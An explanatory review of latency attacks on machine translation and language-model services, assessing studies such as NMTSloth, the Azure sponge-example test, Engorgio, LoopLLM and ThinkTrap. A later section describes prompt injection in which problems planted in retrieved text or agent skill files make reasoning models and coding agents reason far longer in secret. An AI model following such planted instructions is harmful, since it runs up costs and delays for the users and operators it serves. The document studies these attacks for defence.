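The program, also called NMTSloth, needs the model's parameters. It calculates which token in a sentence most affects whether the translation ends, tries small changes there, and keeps the one that gives the longest output. It can add a character, substitute another token, or replace a word with one that preserves the sentence's grammatical structure. Finding a single change took about 16 to 19 seconds on average.

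The team altered 1,000 sentences for each of three public translators, from Google (T5), the research institute AllenAI and the Helsinki-NLP group. The abstract reports that one change raised response time by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor, to about 1.9 to 32.5 times the normal time. Some average increases in the study were smaller than 85%. Adding one character slowed the AllenAI translator by an average of only 27%, and the 85% roughly matches the result for the most effective kind of change on that model.

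An ordinary typing error seems unlikely to set off such a slowdown in a translator, although Chen and colleagues suggest it could. In their own comparison, a program that adds swapped letters, keyboard slips and other random errors raised the average response time by at most 19% on the three translators. The large slowdowns came from choosing the one harmful change among many harmless ones.

Feng and colleagues extended the work to nine models and added a search that does not need the parameters. This search removes one token at a time from the sentence, measures how the output length changes, and then makes small changes where the length changed most. The table gives average slowdown factors on a GPU for six translators after one change, using whichever kind of change worked best. For the first three translators, the figures for the search with access to the parameters are the same as in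 the 2022 study.

| Translator | Maximum output (tokens) | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 200 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| U-DL | 200 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| MarianMT | 512 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| FairSeq | 200 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Keeping the model's parameters secret gave almost no protection, at least when the attacker could try as many inputs as needed and see the length of each output. The choice of model mattered far more. Under attack, FairSeq, Facebook's entry in the 2019 WMT competition, took only about a third longer on average, and even with three changes to the input it took just under twice as long.

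The average slowdown understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can discard the failures and reuse the best input. The most effective single change found with access to the model made FairSeq take about eight times as long.

The output limit explains the most extreme results. The largest increase in output was 128-fold for the Helsinki translator and 50-fold for U-DL, a Brazilian translator. These are exactly the increases that result when a four-token translation runs to a limit of 512 tokens and 200 tokens, respectively. The limit explains the averages much less well. MarianMT had a limit of 512 tokens but slowed less than U-DL, which had a limit of 200. Some translators evidently produce the end-of-sequence token more reliably under attack than others, but neither study establishes why.

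The other three models completed sentences or wrote program code, and one change made them about 7 to 22 times slower on average. Random typing errors also roughly quadrupled the time taken by one of them, the sentence-completion model LaMini-GPT.

The individual rows in the results tables of *LLMEffiChecker* are a better guide to the slowdown than its summary figures. The abstract gives average increases in response time of 325% to 3,244%, while the results section gives 100% to 776% for the six translators. Later papers tend to repeat the abstract's range, which leaves out translators that barely slowed, such as FairSeq.

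Chen and colleagues also tried to recognise the altered sentences before the decoder starts. The encoder runs only once, so they trained a small classifier on its output to separate altered from normal sentences. The classifier's accuracy was at least 87% and nearly always above 98%, and it added less than 1% to the translator's work. The test was easy, though, because the same program had made the altered sentences for both training and testing. An attacker who knew about the classifier could also search for sentences whose encoder output looks normal, which the experiment did not test.

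### Later work and newer translation models

The measurements from these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The models are tiny by current standards (the largest of Feng and colleagues' nine takes up about a gigabyte), and the researchers ran them on their own machines. Shumailov and colleagues also assumed that the model handles one input at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once.

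The same mechanism has been found in other systems whose decoders write one token at a time. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues group NMTSloth with attacks on image captioning and speech recognition because all try to maximise the number of decoder runs. According to Gu and colleagues, altered pictures made captioning up to 5.8 times slower, altered text made speech synthesis up to 5 times longer, and altered recordings slowed speech recognition by up to 40 times. Other researchers have since lengthened the answers and hidden reasoning of large language models, which now do much of the world's translation.

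Newer translators seem less prone to run on by accident. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) compared conventional translation models with language models that had a few sample translations in their prompts. Excessively long output was infrequent even among the conventional models, at 5.6% for Marian and 4.3% for M2M100. The language models made almost no errors of length or repetition, and the 50 worst translations from each contained no repeated tokens. But the comparison used ordinary text, which earlier studies had also found seldom causes trouble. A model that is reliable on ordinary text can still have rare inputs that make it run on, and a determined search would find them.

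Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill in several at a time over repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. The length of the row normally has to be set before the model starts (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *TRAC*), so a translation cannot run past the end of it, whatever happens to the end-of-sequence token. However, ordinary requests waste much of the row. With 128 positions, translations between Chinese and English filled only 12% to 22% of it on average.

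TRAC reduces that waste by predicting the space each translation needs from the number of source tokens and the direction of translation. If the result is empty or suspiciously short, TRAC starts again with the full 128 positions. This roughly doubles the speed, but it also makes the amount of computation depend on the input again. A text that breaks into many tokens would get a longer row, and one that produced a very short translation would trigger a second run. Li and colleagues did not test hostile inputs, but each pass fills at least one position, so even two full-size runs would take at most 256 passes.

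## Slowdowns measured on commercial translation services

Unlike a laboratory setup, where the researcher chooses the model and runs it on their own unshared hardware, a commercial translation service has caches, time limits and other customers. Any of these could change the effect of a hostile request. The best-known test of such a service, on Microsoft's Azure Translator, is the source of the 6,000-fold slowdown figure. It is good evidence that some short texts kept the translator busy for several seconds, but the factor of 6,000 depends on a baseline that is probably wrong.

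### The Azure experiment

Shumailov and colleagues had no information about Azure's model, its training data or its hardware. They paid for access like any other customer and sent texts of exactly 50 characters from a server on the same continent as Azure's. The genetic search described earlier scored each text by its response time alone. The team did four runs back to back, each with 50 rounds and a pool of 500 texts, and sent one request at a time. If the search timed every text once per round, the four runs needed 100,000 requests. The team sent about 200,000 requests in total, including other tests.

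The paper plots the longest response time in each round, both as the team's server measured it and as Azure reported it. In all four runs the search found texts that took far longer than ordinary ones, up to about 6 seconds. The paper gives the mean for ordinary text as 1 millisecond, which makes the increase 6,000-fold. (At least one web copy of the abstract has "111ms to 666s" instead. This is a rendering error that prints each digit three times, and it is easy to miss because the ratio is still 6,000.)

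The slow replies are credible. The times Azure reported rose along with those the team measured, so the network did not cause the delay. Azure might have been deliberately slowing down a busy account, and the team restarted the search several times partly to rule this out. The length of the replies is better evidence against such throttling, which could delay a translation but would not lengthen it. A 50-character sentence normally has a translation of roughly 50 characters, but some of these replies were thousands of characters long, so the decoder had evidently failed to stop.

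Azure also attached confidence scores above 0.9 to its answers to these texts, so an operator would not have found the texts by checking for low confidence.

The search progressed less smoothly than on the team's own machines. The longest response time rose and fell from round to round, and times within the pool varied widely. The suspected cache would explain this, because a text that was slow in one round would come back almost at once in the next and score badly, so the search would have to replace it. If Azure worked this way, an attacker would gain little by sending the same slow text repeatedly.

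### Where the factor of 6,000 comes from

The 6 seconds is the time for the slowest text in a pool, while the 1 millisecond is a mean. The slowest of 500 ordinary sentences also takes longer than their mean, so some of the factor would appear without any attack. It would have been fairer to compare the slowest attack text with the slowest of 500 ordinary sentences.

A bigger problem is that the baseline of 1 millisecond is hard to believe. On the team's own GPU, the WMT16 English–German translator took 56 milliseconds for short natural text, and the other three translators took between 53 and 253. Azure would have had to be more than 50 times as fast. The baseline is even harder to believe for the times measured by the team's server, because these include network delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so even if the translation took no time, a reply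 could arrive that quickly only from a data centre within about 100 kilometres.

Microsoft's published figures are also much higher. Its *Service limits* page gives 150 to 300 milliseconds as the typical response time for texts of up to 100 characters. That page describes the current service, but the figure seems to have been the same around the time of the experiment. In August 2020, a user on Microsoft's forum gave the same range for short requests, with a maximum of 13 seconds, in reply to Martin (2020), *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services*, who had asked why some of his translation requests were timing out. The team probably ran the Azure experiment around then or in the following months. The announcement of the paper's first version, quoted that June in Schneier (2020), *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*, reports slowdowns of "over 100 times" and does not mention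 Azure, and the version with the experiment is dated May 2021.

For comparison, Google Cloud's *Translate text* gives a latency of about 100 milliseconds for Google's conventional translation model. The table shows how much the slowdown factor depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the baseline represents | Slowdown at 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | Mean for ordinary text on Azure, according to Shumailov and colleagues | 6,000 |
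| 56 ms | Their own WMT16 translator on a GPU | 107 |
| 100 ms | Google's conventional model | 60 |
| 150–300 ms | Short texts on Azure, according to Microsoft | 20–40 |

With any baseline between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the slowdown would be 60 to 120 times.

The 6-second response time, however, is unremarkable. Two of the team's laboratory translators took a little over 7 seconds on their worst inputs, compared with about 0.3 seconds on ordinary text. The largest slowdown the team measured on its own translators, with full access to the model, was 43-fold. It would be surprising if an attack guided only by response times measured over a network had produced a slowdown 140 times larger.

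The length of the replies also suggests a slowdown smaller than 6,000-fold. Response time depends mostly on the number of output tokens, so slowing a 50-character translation by that factor would require a reply of about 300,000 characters, and the paper mentions only thousands. A runaway reply might contain strange text that uses more tokens per character, but not enough to explain the difference. An ordinary 50-character sentence has perhaps 12 tokens, so even a 10,000-character reply in which every character was a separate token would require only about 800 times as many decoder runs as usual.

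If short requests take as long as Microsoft's figures suggest, Azure's time limit would have prevented such a slowdown anyway. By those figures, a typical request takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, so the 13-second limit would keep any request from taking more than about 43 to 87 times as long as a typical one.

It is unclear how the team arrived at 1 millisecond. The cache might explain it if the baseline sentences had already been translated, or the time Azure reported might cover only part of the work. It could also be a unit error, like the one in the paper's main results table, which labels seconds as milliseconds. Readers could not spot such an error in the paper's graph, because the vertical axis goes up to 9 seconds and even a baseline of 100 milliseconds would be only about 1% of the way up. Shumailov and colleagues repeated the 1-millisecond baseline in their conference slides without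 explaining it.

The paper's estimate of energy use on Azure has the same weakness. The team could not measure energy there, but suggested that it had probably also risen by a factor of thousands, because energy rose somewhat faster than time in their laboratory tests. If the true slowdown was 20 to 120 times, the same reasoning gives an energy increase of tens to perhaps a couple of hundred times.

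### Precautions and disclosure

Shumailov and colleagues tried to do as little harm as possible. They sent only valid requests of 50 characters each, although Azure then accepted up to 10,000. They worked at night in the data centre's time zone, when cooling is easier and electricity cheaper, and sent one request at a time so that the slow texts would not interfere with one another.

These precautions also limited what the experiment could show. One request at a time occupies a tiny part of a large cloud service, which probably has the most spare capacity at night. The team timed only their own requests, so the experiment provides no evidence that the service slowed down for other customers.

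The team expected longer inputs to have a greater effect. They may be right about the total work, but if the 13-second maximum applied, a single request could have taken only about twice as long as the slowest one they found. A serious attack would have needed many slow requests at once, which the team deliberately avoided sending.

Before publication, the team told Microsoft about the problem and sent it a draft of the paper. They then worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The paper describes no change to the translator. According to the paper, the weakness is not specific to Microsoft, and the team chose Azure because they already knew the platform. They expected other providers to be vulnerable too, but did not test any.

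### One extra letter on Hugging Face

The other well-known timing that may come from a hosted service is the opening example in Chen and colleagues' 2022 study, where one extra letter in a German word raised the response time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. Feng and colleagues repeat it in their later paper and say they used the "HuggingFace API" with a German–English translator from the Helsinki-NLP group. They add a second example with CodeGen, Salesforce's code-generation model, where one extra character raised the time from 0.584 to 9.133 seconds.

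The baseline is much sounder than the one for Azure because it is the same sentence without the extra letter. The slowdown is about 23-fold for the translator and 16-fold for CodeGen. The translator figure is also consistent with the 512-token output limit of the Helsinki translators that the project tested. If the translation of the altered sentence reached that limit, each token took about 40 milliseconds. At that speed, the normal translation would have had about 22 tokens, which is plausible for one sentence.

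However, these two examples are only illustrations, each based on a single pair of timings, with no repeats and no separate measurement of network time. They also may not come from a hosted service. Hugging Face runs models on its own servers for customers who send requests over the internet, but it also publishes a software library that runs the same models on the user's computer. Feng and colleagues use "HuggingFace API" for the library as well, in a passage about the code that loads a model. If they ran the examples through the library, the 20-second figure reflects one translator's performance on a researcher's machine, much like the laboratory results for the same model.

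Even if Hugging Face's servers ran the model, the result would apply to one public model with its default output limit. It would not show how companies that sell translation configure their own models.

### "Bad Characters"

"Bad Characters", a research project led by Nicholas Boucher at Cambridge, tested commercial translators and measured slowdowns, but in separate experiments. It therefore doesn't show that commercial translators can be slowed down, though readers may see it presented as evidence of this.

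Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes ways to change a text's stored characters, and therefore what the tokenizer receives, without visibly changing the text on screen. These include inserting invisible characters and replacing a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same. This would matter for latency attacks because the texts that slowed Azure did not have to look like normal sentences, whereas texts altered in this way do.

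Boucher tested availability on a copy of Fairseq's English–French translator running on the project's own computers. A search made up to five changes in each of 500 sentences and kept the versions that took longest to translate. The search took an average of seven minutes per sentence. The most effective changes were hidden instructions that make software display characters in a different order from how they are stored. All the average slowdowns in Boucher's graph are below about 14-fold, and he notes that Shumailov and colleagues achieved larger ones with visibly strange text. Some of the changes add characters to the input, so part of the extra time comes from the longer text.

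The commercial tests, on Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service, concerned integrity. Boucher measured how far the translations departed from correct ones and did not report how long they took. Because of the cost, he used only 20 sentences and a much shorter search. The altered sentences made for one company's translator also damaged translations by the other's. Slow inputs may not carry over in the same way, and sponge examples mostly did not. Boucher suggests that attackers might slow hosted language services by sending many such texts in parallel, but he did not test this.

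Boucher's account of how companies responded is still useful because it covers some of the same services. The researchers told the companies whose models they had broken and proposed defences, such as cleaning up the text before it reaches the model. More than two years later, Boucher found that the companies had changed almost nothing, except that Google seemed to have made its translator resistant to lookalike letters and invisible characters, though not to the reordering instructions.

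When the project reported a closely related weakness in programming tools, many developers released fixes. Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and data scientists are less accustomed to releasing urgent fixes than operating-system programmers are. A company's security and machine-learning teams may also each expect the other to deal with the problem. Slow translations could easily be neglected for the same reason, since they may look like a performance problem to one team and a security problem to the other.

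### How the services translate in 2026

The Azure experiment is more than five years old. Providers have since changed their models, and some now translate with large language models.

Azure still uses a conventional neural translator by default. Customers can choose a large language model such as GPT-5.4 instead, according to Microsoft's *REST API guide* (2026). This option became generally available in June 2026, and developers can switch between the two kinds of model while their software is running, according to Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026). A single text can have up to 50,000 characters with the conventional translator but only 5,000 with a language model.

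The two options also differ in who pays when a translation runs far too long. Microsoft charges for conventional translation per character of source text, so it bears the cost of any extra output itself. For a language model, it charges per token of input and output. If a guest's review made the model write 100 times as much as it should, the hotel would pay for all the extra output.

Microsoft now gives a maximum response time of 15 seconds for its standard models and 120 seconds for custom ones, which customers train on their own texts. Typical response times are similar for both when requests arrive steadily. A request could take at most 50 to 100 times as long as a typical short one on a standard model, and 400 to 800 times as long on a custom model. These ratios are upper limits and don't indicate whether any text comes close to them.

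Google also lets customers choose between models. According to Google Cloud's *Compare models*, its translation API uses a conventional model by default, but customers can select a "Translation LLM" based on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Google describes the conventional model as up to 20 times as fast as Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose model. Its pages differ on whether the Translation LLM is two or three times as fast as Flash. If those figures hold for the same text, the Translation LLM takes about 7 to 10 times as long as the conventional model, or around 0.7 to 1 second for a translation that takes the conventional model 0.1 seconds. A six-second reply would then be a 60-fold slowdown on the conventional model but only a 6- to 9-fold slowdown on the Translation LLM, although the customer waits equally long. A service can therefore look more resistant to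 attack after moving to a slower model just because its normal response time is longer.

Google also states that translations that follow a customer's own examples can have at most 3,000 characters, and that the service drops the rest. For a 50-character sentence, this limits the growth in output to 60-fold, provided the model stops writing at the limit and the service does not trim a longer reply afterwards.

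Providers have accepted slower translation for better quality before. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* record that when neural translation became the default in 2017, Google warned customers that it might be slower than the older phrase-based method. Customers who needed speed could keep the old method until Google removed it in 2021. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* reports that Google began in December 2025 to use Gemini to improve translations in the Google Translate app, which is a separate product from the API.

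Amazon Translate seems to have stayed closest to the models in the older experiments. *Amazon Translate*, a study guide by Acebedo (2025), describes a neural service with an encoder and a decoder.

Until mid-2026, DeepL, a German translation company, sent API requests that asked for speed or stated no preference to a "Classic" model that was more than two years old. It scheduled these requests to move to a faster version of its "next-gen" model between 27 May and 15 June 2026, and expected response times to stay similar. DeepL describes the next-gen model as running on a large language model, so customers who sent such requests now get translations from a different kind of system, even if they haven't changed their code.

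Measurements of DeepL's speed go out of date quickly. According to DeepL's *Understanding model types*, customers choose between speed and quality, and the company picks the model, which it reserves the right to replace without notice. It upgraded the next-gen model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. Each reply includes the model type, but two tests a few months apart may still time different models under the same name.

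None of the experiments described here timed the language models that Microsoft, Google and DeepL now use for translation. The texts that slowed Azure in 2020 or 2021 would probably have little effect on these models, because inputs found by searching against one model rarely slow another as much. A new search might find texts that do slow them. The providers' published response times do not help predict whether it would, because they describe typical requests, and a latency attack depends on rare texts that take far longer.

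## Long answers and long reasoning in language-model services

The translators in the older experiments stopped after a few hundred tokens at most, so even the longest translations took only seconds. General language models have far higher limits. Wang and colleagues give the output limit of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as 65,000 tokens, about 127 times the Helsinki translators' 512. At 0.02 seconds per token, an answer that long would take about 22 minutes.

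It is also harder to tell when an answer is too long. A translation should be roughly as long as its source, but a ten-word question can need a one-word answer or a whole computer program. Customers may also never see much of the output. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, and providers often hide this text but still charge for it. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models can use more than seven times as many tokens as other models on the same task.

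### What a long answer costs

For a reasoning model, the n output tokens in the earlier formula for response time include r reasoning tokens and a answer tokens. Without a queue, the formula becomes

E + (r + a) × d

where E is again the time to process the input and d the time per token. Suppose the hotel adds a chat assistant to its website, and a guest asks whether the pool is heated. With 0.3 seconds for the input, 0.02 seconds per token, 600 reasoning tokens and 100 answer tokens, the reply takes 14.3 seconds. If something makes the model reason for 8,000 tokens first, the same 100-token answer takes 162.3 seconds, about 11 times as long. At $10 per million output tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the cost of the output rises from 0.7 to 8.1 cents.

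Output length affects time and energy use more than input length because the model processes the whole prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the input and output lengths separately, holding the other at one token. Time and energy hardly changed as the input grew to 1,024 tokens, but rose almost linearly with output length. Prompts can now be a thousand times longer, and processing one that long takes noticeable time.

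The time per token also creeps up during a long answer, because each new token depends on all the text before it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, explain that the total work therefore contains a part that grows with the square of the length. If each earlier output token adds c seconds to a step, n output tokens take about

n × d + c × n² / 2

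If d is 0.02 seconds and c is 0.2 microseconds (both invented values), the second term adds 0.5% to the time for 1,000 tokens and 30% to the time for 60,000.

Most studies of these attacks count tokens instead of timing replies. Token count is a fair guide to response time for replies of moderate length. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), a study of images that make image-reading models write too much, reports tokens, energy and response time. When an earlier attack raised one model's average output from 86 to 332 tokens (3.9 times as many), replies took 3.6 times as long and used 2.9 times as much energy.

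### Searches that use the model's weights

Small spelling changes, which slowed the older translators, have much less effect on newer models. Dong and colleagues tried the changes from *LLMEffiChecker* on seven chat models, and five gave shorter answers than usual.

The Engorgio attack targets the end-of-sequence token directly. It needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A program uses them to calculate how a 32-token prompt affects the probability of stopping at each later position, and adjusts the prompt to lower that probability. Attackers can often get the weights, because many services run models that anyone can download.

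The team tested 13 such models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and compared the attack with 100 ordinary prompts. On Samantha, a chat model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the attack raised the average combined length of prompt and answer from 314 to 3,952 tokens. This is the top of the range given in the paper's abstract, roughly 2 to 13 times. On LLaMA-2-7B, a model trained only to continue text, the increase was just 25%, because 69% of ordinary prompts already reached the 1,024-token limit.

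The chat-model results also depend on temperature. The main figures come from a setting of 0.1, which makes the model's output nearly predictable. Raising the temperature to 0.7 cut the share of the Samantha model's answers that reached a 1,024-token limit from 90% to 24%.

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the end-of-sequence token becomes harder to suppress as an answer grows, and that repetition prolongs answers more reliably. Once a model has repeated itself a few times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation. They measured this with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

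H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Repetition in the user's message had almost no effect on a chat model's entropy, but a few repetitions in the model's own answer brought it close to zero. LoopLLM therefore uses the model's weights to search for 30 tokens that, when added to an ordinary request, make the model start repeating itself.

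The study tested 12 open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters and compared their answers with those to the same kind of request without the addition. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the average answer grew from 298 to 7,439 tokens. The smallest increase was on StableLM-3B, from 222 to 712 tokens with a limit of 1,024.

The team also tested inputs made with two Llama 3 models on two commercial models. The average answer grew from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 (2.7 times as long) and from 437 to 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0 times). The paper reports that 43% of the inputs on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini reached the 2,048-token limit, but it counts an input if at least three of 16 attempts did so. These percentages are therefore not necessarily the chance that a single request reaches the limit.

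In the same study, Engorgio had little effect on the chat model Vicuna-7B, which produced an average of 285 tokens under attack and 233 for ordinary requests. Dong and colleagues had measured 789 under attack. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's, explain the gap. But Dong and colleagues had also used templates with their chat models, so temperature may be part of the explanation. Researchers in this field often find that competing attacks do badly in their own tests. Because the results depend so much on settings, comparisons with ordinary requests are more informative than rankings of attacks.

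### Long answers on request

An attacker may not need to search for inputs that cause long answers. *BenchOverflow* (2026) presents more than 300 plain-language requests of each of nine kinds, such as those that state a length outright, ask for an enormous list or demand an explanation of every step. It measures how long the answers from nine recent open and closed models are, and how much they vary when the same request is repeated. It concludes that plain text reliably produces excessive output, and that putting a general reminder to be concise before the request made this less common on every model.

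Earlier studies found that plain requests for longer output were much less effective. When Dong and colleagues tried this, Samantha's average output fell from 314 to 173 tokens. With the same approach, Li, Liu and colleagues raised Llama 2's average only from 298 to 541 tokens. Newer models may follow such requests more faithfully. A large, specific task also gives a model more to write about than a plain request for length.

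These requests are hard for operators to handle because honest customers send them too. A table with a row for each of 500 products requires a very long answer, and the operator can't tell from the text of the request why the customer wants it.

### Searches through a commercial API

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, showed that a program can find prompts that produce long answers without access to the model's weights. The program sends a short prompt, counts the tokens in the reply and uses the count to choose the next prompts, much as the search on Azure used response time. In June and July 2025 they ran it on eight models through a commercial API, with replies capped at 4,096 tokens. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model that the paper calls "GPT-o4".

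For four of the eight models, the program used 10,000 output tokens to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. For the others, it used up to 100,000. At the prices the paper gives, a search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1, 10 cents on Gemini and 44 cents on the OpenAI model.

The searches used few tokens, but a reply of 4,096 tokens is not extraordinary for a reasoning model. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 used an average of 20,588 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles and 6,259 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. ThinkTrap compared its attack with four other ways of producing long output but not with everyday requests, so it doesn't show how much longer than normal the replies were. The small budget also suggests that some of the models were easy targets, because 10,000 tokens allow only two replies at the cap or about a dozen of 800 tokens,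 which provide little information to guide a search.

The prompts mostly failed on other models. Those found for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, and usually from unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0 as well. They often still worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek material, including some not based on Llama. Li, Wang and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the later training on that material.

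The team measured the fall in throughput to 1% of normal on its own servers. On the commercial API, it counted only output tokens. The abstract mentions commercial services before giving the 1% figure, so readers could easily assume that a commercial service slowed down that much. The team reported the attack to the providers in October 2025.

Other attacks give the model a task that takes many steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues used one of these, ExtendAttack, to prolong reasoning in experiments on their own server.

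### Problems planted in retrieved text

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the request. Kumar and colleagues instead planted a second problem in text that an application retrieves and gives the model along with the user's question. Instructions in the planted text led the model to solve the problem during its hidden reasoning and then answer the user's question as usual. If the hotel's assistant read guest reviews, one planted review could raise the cost of answering every question for which it was retrieved, without the reviewer ever sending the model provider a request.

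The baseline was the same question with a clean version of the text. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for five of the nine models in the main test. It covers two sets of factual questions: FreshQA, where each question came with long extracts from Wikipedia, and SQuAD, where each came with a short passage.

| Model | FreshQA, clean | FreshQA, planted | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, planted |
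|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 150 | 2,940 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 160 | 6,120 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 140 | 2,870 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 220 | 4,450 |

The largest increase in the paper was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD. The same model's increase on FreshQA was 13-fold, although it wrote about as many tokens. The multiple was higher on SQuAD because those questions normally needed very little reasoning, while the planted problem took about the same work on both sets. The number of extra tokens is more useful than the multiple for estimating a bill. GPT-5 wrote about 3,000 extra tokens per question on both sets, which would cost about 3 cents.

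Kumar and colleagues did not time the replies, but at 0.02 seconds per token, o1's extra tokens on SQuAD would add nearly two and a half minutes.

The planted problems changed the accuracy of these five models on FreshQA by at most five percentage points, and in some cases accuracy rose. Lowering o1's "reasoning effort" setting from high to low cut its reasoning under attack from 10,180 to 4,940 tokens, still 14 times the normal amount at that setting. A version of the attack tailored to each text had a larger effect on GPT-5, raising its average from 560 to 15,500 tokens on 50 FreshQA questions. Pictures with distracting details had a smaller effect, with increases of 1.5 to 2.7 times on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.6.

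Kumar and colleagues first released this work in February 2025 and have since added newer models. They conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. On FreshQA, Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900. For OpenAI, they compare o3-mini, which wrote 2,180 tokens, with GPT-5, which wrote 3,610. However, o1 is older than both and wrote twice as many tokens as GPT-5, and on SQuAD GPT-5 wrote fewer than o3-mini. They also compare only the totals under attack, so part of any increase may come from newer models reasoning longer on all prompts.

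The price of each token has risen too. The paper gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million tokens, at which 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. Claude 3.7's output cost $15 per million, so the price of output rose a little over threefold. The paper puts Fable 5's price at more than 16 times Claude 3.7's, but the $3 it uses for the older model appears to be the price of input.

### Tokens, money and delay

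The studies differ in what the attacker needs and in where the models ran.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Where the models ran | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The model's weights | The team's own set-up, including a rented server | Output tokens, and other users' delay on the rented server |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | The weights of the target or of another model | The team's own set-up, plus two commercial models | Output tokens |
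| *BenchOverflow* | Permission to send requests | Open and closed models | Output tokens |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Permission to send requests | A commercial API and the team's own servers | Output tokens on the API, and delay on the servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Control of text that the model reads | Mostly commercial models | Reasoning tokens |

None of these results includes a measured slowdown of a commercial service. The token counts indicate monetary cost fairly directly and the sender's own delay less exactly. They are a poor guide to other users' delay, because Wang and colleagues found that long answers alone barely delay other requests on a server that uses continuous batching.

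### Agents that call tools repeatedly

An agent can multiply these costs because it calls the model many times for one task. After each step, such as opening a file or running a program, the software usually sends the model the whole history again with the new result added. If the first call has c input tokens and each step adds s more, k calls process a total of

k × c + s × k × (k − 1) / 2

input tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, 10 calls process 65,000 tokens and 40 calls process 860,000. Four times as many calls thus mean 13 times as much input. Prefix caching saves much of the repeated work, but the model still has to consult the growing history for every token it writes.

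Kumar and colleagues tested three coding agents on small programming tasks, such as writing a blackjack game. They planted problems in 90 made-up projects, a third in program code, a third in README files (which describe a project) and a third in skill files (which give an agent instructions for a kind of task). Problems in skill files had the largest effect on the agents' reasoning. The table compares these projects with clean ones.

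| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, planted | Output tokens, clean | Output tokens, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

OpenCode's reasoning grew 12.7-fold, the largest increase measured. The abstract gives 17-fold, which matches neither the results nor the conclusion. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

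Counting only reasoning tokens would understate the attack's effect on the other two agents. Claude Code used only about 400 more reasoning tokens but about 8,000 more output tokens, because agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the planted problem. The paper calls Claude Code more robust and describes the effect of the README and code files on it as negligible. With those files, its reasoning rose by only 10–40%, but its output more than doubled. Operators watching for this kind of attack therefore need to count all the tokens an agent generates.

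The tests did not count tool calls, which an attacker can also try to increase. Kumar and colleagues describe OTORA, a 2026 attack that first makes an agent call tools more often than necessary and then lengthens its reasoning. Each unnecessary call adds its result to the history, so the model has more to process at every later step of the task.

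## When one customer's requests delay everyone else's

A slow request delays other customers only if it ties up something they need, such as their turn on a machine or space in its memory. On a server that handles one request at a time, every slow request delays the ones waiting behind it. Modern language-model servers are designed to avoid such delays, and the design works well until the memory is full.

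### One server and one queue

Take a translation server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random and independently of one another, the mean wait before a request starts is

W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the average number of requests arriving per second, S is the time the server needs for a request, and E[S²] is the average of S². The fraction of time the server is busy is ρ, which equals λ times the average of S. Chandrasekar and Kramberger applied this equation, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, to tokens queuing inside a testing program.

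If 5 requests arrive per second and each takes 0.1 seconds, the server is busy half the time (ρ = 0.5) and the mean wait is 5 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.05 seconds. If one 6-second request also arrives every 20 seconds on average, λ × E[S²] rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.05 × 36 = 1.85, and ρ rises to 0.8. The mean wait becomes 1.85 / (2 × 0.2), or about 4.6 seconds, which is about 90 times as long, even though only one request in 101 is slow.

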